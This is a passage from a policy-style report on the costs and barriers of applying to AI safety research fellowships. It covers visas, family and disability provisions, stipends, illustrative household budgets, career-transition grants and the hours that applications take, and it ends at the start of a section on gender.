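The difference again depends on nationality. IOP's *Visa Information*, a conference organiser's guide, lists Americans, Canadians, Australians, Japanese, South Koreans and EU citizens among those who can visit Britain briefly without a visa. Citizens of India, China, Russia and many African, Middle Eastern and Asian countries need one. Many of the people the United States is most likely to turn away would therefore also need help to reach London.

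Britain now requires visitors without a visa to have an electronic travel authorisation, and began enforcing this strictly in February 2026. Visitors with a visa were due to get an electronic record during 2026, according to the University of Oxford. These changes add a step or alter the paperwork but, unlike the US proclamations, do not close the route to nationals of particular countries.

Visitor status is also restrictive. The University of Oxford tells its visiting students that they cannot work, extend the visa from inside the UK or switch to another type of visa. A research fellowship can still qualify under a provision for academic visits, which Pivotal Research's *Entry & Visa Information* (2024) told fellows to use. Fellows from countries without visa-free entry had to apply for a visitor visa first. Pivotal offered guidance and some financial help, but fellows were responsible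 for their own documents.

Pivotal's guidance also suggested ways for fellows to show border officials that they would go home afterwards. A return ticket would usually be enough. Fellows could also show a letter from an employer granting leave and stating their position and salary, but someone who had resigned to attend would not have one. The guidance did not cover stays of more than six months. Nine weeks plus the longest extension is about eight months, which is longer than a normal visit allows, so a strong fellow might have to finish the project abroad or find another visa.

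LASR Labs, GovAI and ERA offer more visa support. LASR Labs supports fellows through Government Authorised Exchange, a scheme for temporary work visas. GovAI can sponsor three-month work visas, and ERA sponsors visas and pays for them. For an Indian engineer, these offers may matter more than any difference between the programs' research agendas. They also show that a British program can provide visa support if it has access to a suitable scheme and the staff to run it.

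Sponsorship still takes time and may limit travel. GovAI warns successful applicants that for part of the process they will have to stay in the country where they applied. It plans to announce decisions in October, roughly 11 to 15 weeks before the start. Pivotal promised decisions by May 22 for a program that began on June 29, which left 38 days. That might have been easy for someone who could enter without a visa, but a person who needed an appointment, a bank statement and a translated birth certificate would have had to start at once.

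### Partners, children and leave

A J-1 holder's family can apply for J-2 visas if the J-1 category and the sponsor allow dependants. *J-1 Dependents*, from the Medical University of South Carolina, which sponsors exchange visitors, lists spouses and children under 21 as eligible, but not unmarried partners, parents or siblings. An unmarried partner would need another way to enter the country, however long the couple have lived together, and a participant who cares for a parent could not bring that parent as a dependant.

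Sponsors also set conditions on money and housing. MUSC requires at least $2,600 a month for the visitor, $700 for a spouse and $425 for each child, so a couple with two children would have to show $4,150 a month. Everyone must also have health insurance. MATS's stipend would meet MUSC's income requirement, though another sponsor may set a different one. Dependants have to live at the same address as the visitor.

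A J-2 spouse may apply for permission to work, as long as the income is not meant to support the J-1 holder, but this is of little use in a short program. The Medical University of South Carolina advises dependants to wait at least 60 days before applying. In a 12-week program, that leaves at most 24 days for the government to decide and the spouse to find a job before the program and the work permission end. A spouse who comes for the three months will probably go without pay unless an employer at home offers paid leave.

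The requirement to share an address makes a program's housing important. MATS, CBAI and ARENA provide accommodation, but none of them states in its published terms whether a partner or child may stay there. If the room is in a shared house, a family may have to turn down the free housing and pay for a flat. Pivotal gives fellows from outside London a cash contribution, which at least lets a family choose where to live. ERA tells fellows that its stipend takes rent into account and advises them on finding a place.

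None of the ten programs mentions childcare in its terms. They do not list nurseries near the office, offer to pay for a carer or say whether evening events are optional for parents. They also do not say what happens if a fellow falls ill for three weeks, becomes pregnant or has to go home for a funeral. Fellows on a stipend often cannot rely on a contract or the law to answer such questions, as employees usually can, so a program's written terms matter more to them.

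The programs say slightly more about disability. GovAI invites people to get in touch if they need help with the application because of a disability, but does not say what it could change during the fellowship. ERA has a member of staff for fellows' wellbeing and offers individual support. An applicant who uses a wheelchair still cannot tell from these terms whether the office has a lift or the housing has a step-free shower.

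Academic fellowships outside the field sometimes publish more about family circumstances. In its *Visiting Fellowships 2023 frequently asked questions*, the British Academy said that it tries to be flexible about parental responsibilities, childcare, long-term sickness and disability, and invited applicants to ask. The University of Warwick tells visiting fellows that it will look for other accommodation if they bring a partner or children, although it covers only the fellow's own travel. Neither promise is generous or very precise, but both are easy to make, and a parent who reads them knows that the institution expects such questions.

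### Exceptions that people have to ask for

Programs may make accommodations that their rules don't mention. A program may have housed several families without mentioning children in its rules, and an organiser may be willing to pay for a fellow's babysitter from a discretionary budget. It is also possible for a program to invite requests and turn down nearly all of them. None of the programs say in their terms how many people asked to work remotely or part-time, or how many were allowed to.

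This uncertainty deters people from applying even when the organisers would grant their request. In the earlier example of a staged MATS application, an applicant who valued their time at $30 an hour needed a place to be worth about $5,900 more than it cost. If the applicant can accept only a remote place and thinks there is an even chance that a mentor will agree, the figure doubles to about $11,900. A father who assumes that the answer will be no will not apply, and the organisers will not know that they lost an applicant whose request they would have granted.

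It also matters how early applicants can find out whether a program will accommodate them. MATS asks them to state their availability in the application. ERA is willing to discuss remote work once it has made an offer, so an applicant may complete a form, two interviews and a reference check before learning whether they can accept the place. ERA's application is short, so most applicants would lose little time, but a similar delay would waste much more time if the application took 24 hours to complete.

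If applicants wait for an offer before asking for an exception, reviewers cannot mark them down for needing one. Waiting also saves organisers from negotiating with hundreds of people they will never admit. But programs could publish general information without negotiating, such as how many fellows took part remotely last year, and mentors could say in their stream descriptions whether they would consider remote participation.

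Some people are also more likely than others to ask for exceptions. A professor who has negotiated a sabbatical before may read "full-time and in-person" as negotiable, while someone from a country or workplace where rules are strictly applied may decide not to apply. Organisers who judge demand by the number of requests will hear mostly from people who are used to negotiating. GovAI's invitation to senior candidates partly corrects this, but only for people who already think of themselves as exceptional.

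The published terms also contain mistakes. MATS lists a December start for the extension of a program that begins in January. ERA says on its home page that it covers lodging, but says in its FAQ that it neither provides nor guarantees accommodation. This discrepancy is a nuisance for a single student with savings, who can settle it with an email, but a parent needs the answer before deciding whether to give notice on a family home.

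## What taking part costs: pay, lost income and household budgets

MATS will pay fellows who start in January 2027 a stipend of $1,600 a week, or $19,200 for the full 12 weeks. It also provides housing, travel, and weekday lunches and dinners. The stipend is 28% higher than the $15,000 MATS offered for summer 2026, which was also 12 weeks.

Stipends in London have gone up too. Nawab (2026), in *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*, advertised £11,000 for LASR Labs' 13-week program from July to October. From January, the stipend will be £15,000, an increase of 36%. LASR Labs covers flights and food, but fellows have to pay their London rent out of the stipend. GovAI pays £12,000 for three months, with some help towards travel, according to After School Africa's online listing, *GovAI UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track (£12,000 Salary)*.

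Pivotal offered £5,000 for nine weeks in 2025. By summer 2026 it offered £6,000, plus £2,000 towards housing for people from outside London. Senior fellows got £8,000. Pivotal is the only one of these programs that advertises higher pay for senior fellows. The £2,000 difference is fairly small, an eighth of what the early-career professional in Pivotal's example would give up.

In the United States, Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* offered $8,400 a month for five months to fellows starting in January 2026, and does not list housing as a benefit. According to Constellation's *Visiting Fellows*, the organisation provided housing and local transport in an earlier round, and a charity gave accepted Astra applicants $15,000 for ten weeks of research. The cash payment has since risen by about $1,900 a month, so a fellow whose rent is more than that may be worse off than before. Effective Altruism's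 *Opportunities Board* listed another ten-week fellowship for fall 2026, also at $15,000, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. CBAI's spring fellowship also ran for ten weeks in Cambridge.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, pays far more. It offered the safety fellows it planned to take in May and July 2026 $3,850 a week in the United States or £2,310 in Britain, for four months. A job-board copy of its notice for January 2027 lists $4,615 a week (an annual rate of about $240,000) or £3,440. The later figures are for economics and policy fellows, so part of the increase may reflect the different field.

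| Program | Latest weekly stipend | Earlier weekly stipend | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | $1,600 (winter 2027) | $1,250 (summer 2026) | Provided |
| Astra | $1,938 (January 2026) | $1,500 (an earlier round) | None listed; provided earlier |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts, fellowship | $1,500 (fall 2026) | – | None listed |
| Anthropic | $4,615 (January 2027, economics and policy) | $3,850 (mid-2026, safety) | None listed |
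| LASR Labs | £1,154 (winter 2027) | £846 (summer 2026) | None listed |
| GovAI | £1,000 (winter 2027) | – | None listed |
| Pivotal | £667, or £889 for senior fellows (summer 2026) | £556 (2025) | £2,000 contribution |

Anthropic designed its first cohort, in 2025, mainly to help mid-career technical professionals move into safety research, and they can accept this level of pay with much less sacrifice. Fellows can work remotely within the United States, Britain or Canada, but they need permission to work in one of those countries, and Anthropic cannot sponsor visas. The best-paid program is therefore closed to most people in poorer countries, where the money would buy the most.

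### Places without a stipend

Constellation's visiting fellows already work in the field and get no stipend. If their employers keep paying them, three months in Berkeley with free housing, travel and meals may cost them very little. An independent researcher between grants would have no income. Constellation asks people in that position to mention it when they apply, and may arrange a paid residency or help them find funding.

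The Deep Field Fellowship is likely to be harder to afford because it also takes newcomers. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, will hold the eight-week program in San Francisco from February 1 to March 26, 2027. BlueDot says it covers flights, housing and food, but it lists no stipend. Someone who takes eight weeks of unpaid leave from a full-time job at $30 an hour gives up $9,600 before tax and still has to pay bills at home.

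### Four household budgets

The value of a $19,200 stipend depends on what a person earns now and which costs continue while they are away. The four budgets below compare 12 weeks in Berkeley on the January 2027 terms with 12 weeks at home. The stipend, housing and travel are those that MATS offers. The other figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and actual wages, rents and care costs vary widely. The budgets leave out food because MATS provides ten meals a week.

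The recent graduate earns $30 an hour. Her lease is about to end, so going to Berkeley saves her three months' rent at $1,000 a month.

The software engineer earns $90 an hour and has a mortgage, a small child and a partner who also works. While he is away, the family pays another $400 a week for childcare. He also loses his employer's health insurance and pays $2,000 a month to replace it.

The researcher lives in a lower-income country and takes home $1,000 a month. She keeps her flat while she is away. Before leaving, she spends $1,000 on a visa, documents and a trip to the embassy.

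The carer also earns $30 an hour and lives with her father, who needs help in the evenings and at night. To replace herself, she has to pay for 50 hours of care a week at $25 an hour, or $1,250 a week.

MATS does not list health insurance among what it provides, so everyone except the engineer pays $300 a month for it. Fellows may also owe tax on the stipend, depending on where they are resident. The budgets use an assumed tax rate of 30% for the engineer and 20% for the other three. The same rates apply to their wages, except for the researcher's, which are already after tax.

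| Over 12 weeks | Graduate | Engineer | Researcher abroad | Carer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $19,200 | $19,200 | $19,200 | $19,200 |
| Tax on stipend | −$3,840 | −$5,760 | −$3,840 | −$3,840 |
| Lost take-home pay | −$11,520 | −$30,240 | −$3,000 | −$11,520 |
| Rent saved | $3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra care | 0 | −$4,800 | 0 | −$15,000 |
| Health insurance | −$900 | −$6,000 | −$900 | −$900 |
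| Visa and documents | 0 | 0 | −$1,000 | 0 |
| Gain or loss | $5,940 | −$27,600 | $10,460 | −$12,060 |

The researcher ends up $38,060 better off than the engineer on the same stipend. Most of the engineer's loss is pay. MATS pays the equivalent of $40 an hour, or about $83,000 a year, so anyone who earns more takes a pay cut, before any other costs. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* criticizes fellowships for asking established professionals to take a "massive pay cut". That is a fair description for the engineer, since the stipend is 44% of his salary, but the graduate gets a raise of a third.

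The table omits the engineer's mortgage because he would pay it whether or not he went, but it still affects whether he can go. After tax, childcare and insurance, he has $2,640 of the stipend left. If the mortgage is $3,000 a month, three payments come to $9,000. The family has to cover the other $6,360 from his partner's pay or from savings, and a household with neither could not make the payments.

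The stipend increase since summer 2026 has cut the engineer's loss by only about a tenth, from $30,540 on the old stipend of $15,000. It has more than doubled the graduate's gain, from $2,580. A higher flat stipend therefore mostly rewards people who could already afford to come, although it also helps those who were only slightly short. To cover the engineer's loss, MATS would have to pay him about $4,900 a week, or three times the present rate. That is close to the stipend for Anthropic's economics and policy fellows. Even the $3,850 a week that Anthropic offered its safety fellows in mid-2026 works out at $96 an hour, slightly more than the engineer earns now.

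A large enough stipend increase for everyone would be expensive. If MATS paid 120 fellows $4,900 a week for 12 weeks, it would spend about $4.8 million more on stipends than it does at $1,600. The same money would pay for nearly 250 more fellows at the current stipend, not counting their housing and supervision. Paying more only to people with high salaries would cost less, but organisers would have to explain to graduates why engineers get three times as much for the same work. Childcare and insurance payments may be easier to defend because they cover costs that only some fellows have.

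The carer and the graduate have the same job, salary and stipend, but the carer ends up $18,000 worse off than the graduate. The difference is $15,000 for care and $3,000 in rent that she has to keep paying while her father lives in the flat. She would break even only if she found care for $245 a week, perhaps because a brother took most of the nights. If a mentor let her work remotely for the full 40 hours, she would pay for no extra care and gain $2,940. This would also save MATS the cost of housing her.

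The stipend is more than six times the researcher's ordinary pay, but she has to spend $1,000, a whole month's income, before the program pays her anything. If the embassy refuses her a visa, she does not get that money back. She would need even more savings if a program reimbursed flights instead of booking them. An advance of $1,000 would help her more than a higher stipend, and would cost the program almost nothing if she attended and repaid it from her first payments. Even with an advance, visa problems may still prevent her from attending.

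Part-time work would help the engineer more than any of the increases so far. MATS pays in proportion to hours, so 20 hours a week would bring in $9,600. If he lived near the office and his employer let him work the other 20 hours, he could keep half his salary. If he also kept his health insurance and needed no extra childcare, his loss would fall from $27,600 to $8,400. But MATS reserves half-time places for exceptional candidates, and few employers may be willing to let him work half-time for three months.

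The same stipend is a very uneven test of commitment. The graduate would gain money by going, the carer would lose $12,060, and the engineer would lose more than twice that. Some people do accept losses like these. At least three of the professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families.

### When the stipend stops

Fellows who resign to take part may have no income when the program ends. The engineer's usual take-home pay is $10,920 a month, so a three-month search for a new job would cost him $32,760, more than the program itself would cost him. He would avoid that loss if his employer kept his old job open. Three months without work would cost the graduate $12,480, and her gain would be gone after about six weeks. The researcher's gain would replace her usual income for ten months, provided she went home.

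LASR Labs reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, and MATS reports about 80%. More than 35% of past fellows at Anthropic later joined the company full-time. These figures suggest that most fellows eventually find work in the field, but they don't include how long the search took, which someone with a mortgage needs to know before resigning.

An extension can postpone the problem. MATS arranges a stipend and housing for another six or twelve months, and accepts about 80% of the fellows who apply. About 90% of extension applications succeeded in the last Pivotal cohort that Häberli and colleagues describe. The graduate may therefore have close to a year of income if her project goes well. For the engineer, six more months at the same weekly stipend would cost a further $36,400 in take-home pay. MATS requires the mentor's endorsement for an extension, so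 fellows can't count on one when they resign from their jobs.

Some fellows go on to another fellowship. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programs. He found that 21.5% had taken part in at least one other fellowship, and 11.1% had gone on to another afterwards. This second share was 20.2% at ERA and 6.9% at MATS. The true shares may be higher. Clay included only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he warns that people are less likely to list less competitive programs. Some were also still in their fellowship and had not yet had time to start another.

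Clay considers it inefficient for one fellow in ten to go on to another program at a similar level. A commenter replied that some people might need six months of funding and mentorship to change careers, where others need three. Both could be right, but a second program is easier to take for someone with few commitments, because it can mean another move and often a period without pay in between. A fellow who finished at LASR Labs on October 16 and had a place at MATS from January 19 would wait more than three months. Spread from the start of the first program to the start of the second, the £11,000 from LASR Labs comes to about £420 a week. A family could not easily live on that in London, though a recent graduate could perhaps spend the autumn at her parents' house.

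### Grants for changing careers

BlueDot is one of two funders that offer larger sums to people moving into the field. Its *Career Transition Grants* range from $20,000 to $200,000 and cover work on biological threats as well as AI safety. BlueDot has awarded $5.3 million in 84 grants so far, or about $63,000 each. The number of grants is small compared with the 2,000 or more people expected to finish AI safety research programs in 2026 alone. The application takes about 45 minutes, and BlueDot usually decides in about two weeks.

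Applicants for BlueDot's grant need evidence that they have already begun to move into AI safety, such as research, writing or comparable achievements in another field. They don't have to show that they need the grant to make the change. BlueDot agrees the amount with each person based on their plan and needs, and meets them regularly during the grant. If they find a full-time job before the grant ends, they return any unspent money. Like a stipend, the grant is not a salary, and recipients have to handle their own tax.

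Unlike a flat stipend, a grant that varies with a person's needs could pay for the engineer's health insurance and the months he spends looking for work, without paying the graduate for costs she doesn't have. He loses a total of $60,360 over the program and a three-month job search. At a tax rate of 30%, the average grant would leave him with about $44,000, nearly three-quarters of his loss. BlueDot's upper limit is high enough to cover all of it.

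Recipients of BlueDot's funding have to work on the transition full-time and cannot keep even a part-time job. This rules out an engineer who cut his hours to look after his child and studies on his free days, as well as a carer who keeps a part-time job to pay the rent. BlueDot also cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including India, China and Russia. Someone in Pune might therefore face a visa problem and a month's upfront costs without being able to receive BlueDot's funding.

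People who need less can apply for a smaller grant. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* cover time and living costs, among other things, up to $20,000, and the application takes about 15 minutes. According to BlueDot's *Grants*, the organisation has given out $4.3 million in 1,359 Rapid Grants. The average is about $3,200, or two weeks of the MATS stipend, so most awards must be far below the limit. The carer would need about $15,100 before tax to break even, which is too little for a Career Transition Grant and nearly five times the average Rapid Grant. Rapid Grants exclude the same countries.

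The other large funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *Career development and transition funding* is open to people in any country and at any career stage. It can fund unpaid internships, independent study, university degrees and periods spent exploring a new field. One of its examples is a professor who wants to take a year's sabbatical. Open Philanthropy announced broader eligibility for this funding in *Updates to Open Phil's career development and transition*. Applicants write a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, and a budget of up to half a page.

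Coefficient Giving has funded part-time work at least once. Robi Rahman, a chemical engineer by training, received a grant for four months of part-time study and internships while finishing a master's degree. He later worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, and now works on AI governance. Another recipient, Cecil Abungu, used one grant to move from constitutional law into AI governance and a second to pay for a doctorate at Cambridge. He said that without the second grant he would probably have had to do other work to pay for the doctorate.

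Coefficient Giving chose these examples from its successes, so they don't show how often a grant leads to a career in the field. A grant may also speed up a change that would have happened anyway. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a startup, estimated that without his grant he would have moved into AI safety several months later than he did. That delay may still matter a great deal in a field where people expect rapid change. Coefficient Giving does not publish the size of a typical grant or the number it has made, so applicants have little idea how much to ask for.

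Choosing among these grants takes some effort. A person in India can apply to Coefficient Giving but not to BlueDot. Someone who wants to keep a part-time job has to avoid Career Transition Grants, and someone who wants to take a master's degree will usually do better with Coefficient Giving. Neither funder lists topping up a program's stipend as a use for its grants, although the engineer and the carer need this. Coefficient Giving asks recipients to report other income and may reduce a grant because of it. BlueDot redirects people who apply for the wrong one of its grants. In May 2026 the two organisations began jointly reviewing applications to Coefficient Giving's program, but planned to stop after several weeks.

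The timing of grants is also awkward. Someone who gets an offer from MATS in mid-November and applies to BlueDot the same day can expect an answer around the end of the month. Coefficient Giving aims to decide within six weeks, or by the end of December, though it may be able to move faster if asked. By then, anyone who has to give a month's notice would already have had to resign. Applicants decide whether to apply to MATS even earlier, in August or early September, when they have no grant to count on. A grant that the engineer can seek only after an offer may come too late to persuade him to apply, whereas a promise of funding to anyone who won a place would let him take the money into account when deciding.

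## What application records show: hours spent, numbers applying and who they are

Three people have published the hours they spent applying to MATS. One of them, who writes as yeedrag, also logged his hours for six other programs in the 2025–26 season. He spent 22 hours on MATS and about 60 hours on all seven applications, with the two-hour coding test that MATS and Astra share counted once.

| Program | Hours | Outcome |
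|---|---|---|
| MATS | 22 | Work test from one mentor, no offer |
| Astra | 17.5 | Offer, which he accepted |
| SPAR | 9 | Offer |
| LASR Labs | 4 | Declined the final interview |
| ERA | 3.5 | Offer |
| CHAI | 3 | Still waiting |
| MARS | 3 | Rejected in the second round |

SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) runs online, and MARS (Mentorship for Alignment Research Students) is online apart from two weeks in Cambridge. Neither pays participants. The log lists a total of 4 hours for the MARS application, but the entries for its parts add up to 3. Applying to the five in-person programs took 48 of the 60 hours. Someone with two free hours each weekday evening would need nearly five weeks to do that.

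Some of the low figures are for applications he did not finish. He withdrew from LASR Labs before the final interview because Astra had accepted him. He had also not yet heard back from CHAI, so a complete application to either program would probably take longer. ERA's process, his favourite by far, took 3.5 hours from start to offer, including a final interview that he found difficult.

The short applications also took him less time because most programs ask similar questions, and he mostly pasted in answers he had polished for the long MATS application. Someone who applied only to ERA might need more than the two hours he spent on its form.

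Nearly half of his time went on tasks for individual streams and mentors. Stream questions and a work test took 16 hours at MATS, and work tests and a research assessment took 12 hours at Astra. Applicants have five consecutive hours for Astra's research assessment, in which they receive a topic, form hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. A parent might not be able to find five hours in a row, even if they could spread five hours over a week.

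The other two logs cover only MATS, and both record more hours. A candidate for summer 2024 tracked 31 hours, according to *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*. Twelve mentors invited this person to an interview and five made offers, which is unusual. The autumn 2026 fellow estimated in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* that similar people would need 24 hours, but had spent 35 to 40. Writing about 4,500 words of answers for nine streams took 20 to 25 of those hours, and eight of the streams rejected the application.

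Much of this work fell within a few days. The summer 2024 applicant spent 14 hours on MATS in one week, mostly on nine interviews, and would have liked to spread them out. The autumn 2026 fellow had about a week to do 24 to 29 hours of tests and essays, and also had a software engineering internship that summer. A job therefore doesn't rule out a successful application, at least for someone who can give up most evenings and a weekend.

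All three people received at least one offer, so the logs are a better guide to what a successful application takes than to what an average one takes.

Choosing mentors takes time too. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, the South African fellow points out that spending 20 minutes on each of ten mentors takes more than three hours, before an applicant has answered a single question. He also had trouble with proctoring software, which monitors test-takers. One session ended without explanation, and he could submit his application only because he had recorded his own screen. Another time the software rejected his home internet connection, and he had to use his phone's data for a three-hour video call.

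He argues that unclear timetables select for people with a lot of time instead of the best candidates. Programs also tend to set their deadlines on the same weekend, so a week may be enough for one program's second round but not for several. He asks programs to allow two weekends, especially if they want applicants with full-time jobs.

People with more time can also apply to more projects within a program. SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives fall 2025 acceptance rates of 13% for people who applied to one or two projects, 20% for three to five and 33% for six to ten. These differences may exaggerate the benefit of extra applications, because people with more relevant skills can apply to more projects. The choice of project also matters, since the most popular one received 249 applications and the least popular five.

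MATS, by contrast, told applicants for autumn 2026 that applying to more streams would not improve their results much. The fellow who applied to nine regretted ignoring this advice and recommends three to five. If MATS is right, it could limit how many streams each person can apply to, which would save applicants and mentors time and do little harm to anyone's chances.

### Neel Nanda's research task

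Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. He also runs a MATS stream with its own application. In the round that closed in August 2025, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem of their choice. They could spend up to two more hours writing a summary. The terms do not mention payment for this task.

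About 32 applicants then enter a five-week online exploration phase with a stipend. They prepare part-time for three weeks and work full-time on a project in pairs for two weeks. About eight go on to 12 weeks of in-person research. The next round also had a five-week online phase for about 32 people, from February 2 to March 6, 2026, according to the mailing-list notice *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (DMANET, 2025).

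Nanda says he asks for so much work because he wants to find the most promising people rather than those with the best credentials, and because he thinks the task is a fairly realistic trial of research. He also designed it to be useful to people he rejects, some of whom told him they enjoyed it so much that they decided to become researchers.

His choices suggest that the task helps people without a record in the field. Five of his eight fellows in summer 2025 had done little interpretability research before, and earlier fellows include undergraduates, professors and startup founders. A career changer with an unusual CV may prefer 12 hours of research to a two-hour form mostly about past experience.

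Applying is still a large commitment for someone with a job. After the unpaid task, an employee might have to use two weeks of leave for the full-time part of the online phase, with about a one-in-four chance of reaching the in-person program. Nanda warns that busy people may struggle to find the time. He also warns people in Asia that most events, though optional, run from 5 to 8 p.m. British time, which in winter is 10:30 p.m. to 1:30 a.m. in Delhi.

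People can benefit from the online phase even if they go no further. In summer 2025, five of them found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers. The phase also lets people try paid research for five weeks before they have to move to Berkeley, which could help a parent who is unsure about changing careers.

### Shorter forms

For summer 2026, MATS shortened its first application form and reported that most people finished it in one to two hours. Yeedrag had spent four hours on the previous cohort's version. If the change saved each of the 2,203 applicants two and a half hours, it saved about 5,500 hours in all.

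MATS kept the one-to-two-hour form for autumn 2026, but the January 2027 form is longer again. It includes two answers of 200 to 600 words each, a 20-minute reasoning test and, for some tracks, one to three further questions.

A shorter first form helps most the applicants who don't get past that stage. The fellow who spent 35 to 40 hours applying spent only two of them on the form, so removing it entirely would have saved about 5% of the time. A shorter form may therefore not make mid-career applicants more willing to apply if they look at the whole process before starting.

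In *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, Pivotal Research estimated that the general form took an hour and each mentor's section another 15 to 90 minutes. Its calculator showed that application time was a meaningful part of the burden of applying for many people. For summer 2026, Pivotal cut the main form to under an hour for most people and made a larger cut to the mentor sections, to 15 to 30 minutes each.

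With two mentors, the longest likely time falls from four hours to two, which is short enough to make applying worthwhile for the early-career professional in Pivotal's example. Shortlisted applicants still have to do a video interview, a work task and a personal interview, but by then their chances are much better.

### Why more people applied to MATS

The most detailed figures on MATS applicants, including several in earlier sections, come from an unsigned website of MATS selection data, dated May 10, 2026 and based on anonymised application records. The site's commentary appears to be machine-written and sometimes contradicts its own tables. MATS's announced summer 2026 cohort size fits the number of offers on the site but doesn't confirm the number of applicants.

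MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the number of completed applications for five cohorts. Winter cohorts attract fewer applicants than summer ones, so it makes sense to compare each cohort with the one from the same season a year earlier.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | – |
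| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | +23% |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | +48% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | +52% |

The last figure counts seven people twice, so other counts for that summer start from 2,203. Applications rose by 52% when MATS introduced the shorter form, but they had already risen by 48% the winter before, with the longer one still in use.

The apparent effect of the shorter form depends on how many people would have applied without it. If applications had grown by 23% again, MATS would have received about 1,786, so the form might have brought in 424 more. If they had grown by 48%, it might have brought in only 64 more.

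MATS co-director Ryan Kidd wrote in September 2025 that applications had been rising by 70% a year (Kidd, 2025, *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*). At that rate, MATS would have received about 2,472 applications for summer 2026, 262 more than it did. His growth rate is higher than any in the table, perhaps because it covers a longer period.

At the same time, the stipend rose from $12,000 in summer 2025 to $15,000. MATS also opened applications in mid-December instead of mid-March, so more students may still have had their summer free. Interest in the field was growing quickly too, and Kidd relayed a report that applications to BlueDot were increasing 4.7-fold each year. Any of these changes could explain part of the rise.

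Comparisons with later cohorts will be no easier, because in autumn 2026 MATS began running three cohorts a year and added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organisations. Some applicants may now wait for the cohort that suits them.

MATS could measure the effect of form length by randomly giving people who start an application a longer or shorter form, then comparing how many finish and how strong the finishers are. Researchers have run similar experiments in other job markets. Even a count of people who start the form and abandon it would help, because the published figures cover only completed applications.

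The chance of an offer also varies by track. For summer 2026, MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives an overall offer rate of 5.7%, with 6.4% for people who selected the empirical track, 3.8% for policy and strategy, and 2.2% for compute infrastructure. People could select several tracks, so some of these offers came through another track. But a lawyer who can apply only to policy streams may have a below-average chance of an offer, and so less reason to spend 20 hours applying.

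### People who apply again

About a quarter of applicants for summer 2026 had applied to MATS before. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants as people they would like to supervise, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Returning applicants therefore made up nearly half of the applicants mentors ranked.

Some repeat applicants had probably gained experience or learned to write a better application since their last attempt. Others may have been strong from the start, while weaker candidates gave up after one rejection. The site's commentary attributes most of the gap to the early stages. But among people on the empirical track whose applications reached the mentors, the rates were still 25.9% and 14.6%.

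MATS encourages people to reapply, does not count earlier attempts against them and routinely accepts people after numerous applications. Many successful applicants have therefore spent the time to apply at least twice. This policy helps a student who can try again every few months, but an engineer who gave up family weekends for the first attempt may not be able to do so again, even if a second application would have a much better chance.

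For January 2027, MATS let people who had applied earlier in 2026 fill in the form automatically from their previous application. This takes MATS little effort and could help hundreds of people in a cohort the size of summer 2026's. But applicants still have to take any new tests and answer new stream questions.

### Sharing tests, references and forms

Programs also save applicants time when they accept each other's test scores. Astra accepted yeedrag's coding score from MATS, which saved him two hours. The summer 2024 applicant sent MATS a coding score from an earlier application to Anthropic.

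Sharing references between programs mainly helps referees. Yeedrag named the same two people for MATS and Astra, which collected their references together. MATS contacts referees only for selected candidates in its second stage, and ERA doesn't ask for names until an applicant has passed the first round. Applicants can then wait to ask a former manager for a favour until they know whether they have a serious chance.

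References can also be an obstacle for people from outside the field. Constellation encourages Astra applicants to include a referee from its own network if they can. In the MATS data, the type of reference most strongly associated with selection was one from someone at an AI safety organisation. A hospital manager in Leeds may have excellent referees whom no mentor has heard of. Sharing references among programs would save time, but mentors still wouldn't know the referees.

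The South African fellow proposes that programs write letters for strong candidates they reject. Each letter would describe the candidate's strengths and weaknesses, explain why the program made no offer, and include the application answers. Another program could then move the candidate forward more quickly. This would give people without contacts a reference from inside the field, though only if they had already made one strong application. He thinks large programs such as MATS, Astra and Anthropic's would have to start the practice.

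Several people have proposed a common application. Applicants would fill in one form, choose which organisations could see it, and perhaps take a shared interview or work test. Another version would use a short preliminary form to identify people with almost no chance before they spend time on longer applications.

A recruiter who explored the idea of a common application with a funder surveyed several dozen AI organisations and charities. About 20 said they would use one, at least for operations jobs. But most wanted to keep their own advertising and selection as well. They also worried that if one central body vetted everyone, its mistakes would affect every organisation that relied on it.

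The recruiter estimated that a common application with shared vetting would save organisations 500 to 1,350 hours a year but take more time than that to run, partly because a general form attracts many people who don't suit any particular job. The estimate was for hiring, so it may not apply to research programs, whose requirements differ less from one another than those of jobs do.

It also left out the time applicants would save. After MATS, yeedrag spent nine hours on the first forms for Astra, ERA, LASR Labs, CHAI and MARS. If a common form saved 150 people nine hours each, the total would match the recruiter's highest estimate of the time organisations would save. But applicants have no budget for such a system, and the organisations that could pay for it would get only part of the benefit.

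Even so, nine hours is only 15% of the 60 that yeedrag spent. Programs would save applicants more time by sharing work tests and longer research tasks, but mentors want to test for different things. Some hiring managers also value separate applications as a sign of who wants a particular job, though applying is weak evidence of that when people need to apply to many places for a reasonable chance of one offer.

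Applicants can save time by using AI to write their answers, but MATS's selection data suggest that reviewers implicitly penalised applications with a higher share of apparently AI-written text. The site recommends that MATS make its policy on AI use clearer. Nanda already tells applicants that he encourages AI use in his research task but will reject careless AI-written work. A clear policy would be especially useful to people who write in English as a second language and want help with their wording.

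### Men and women

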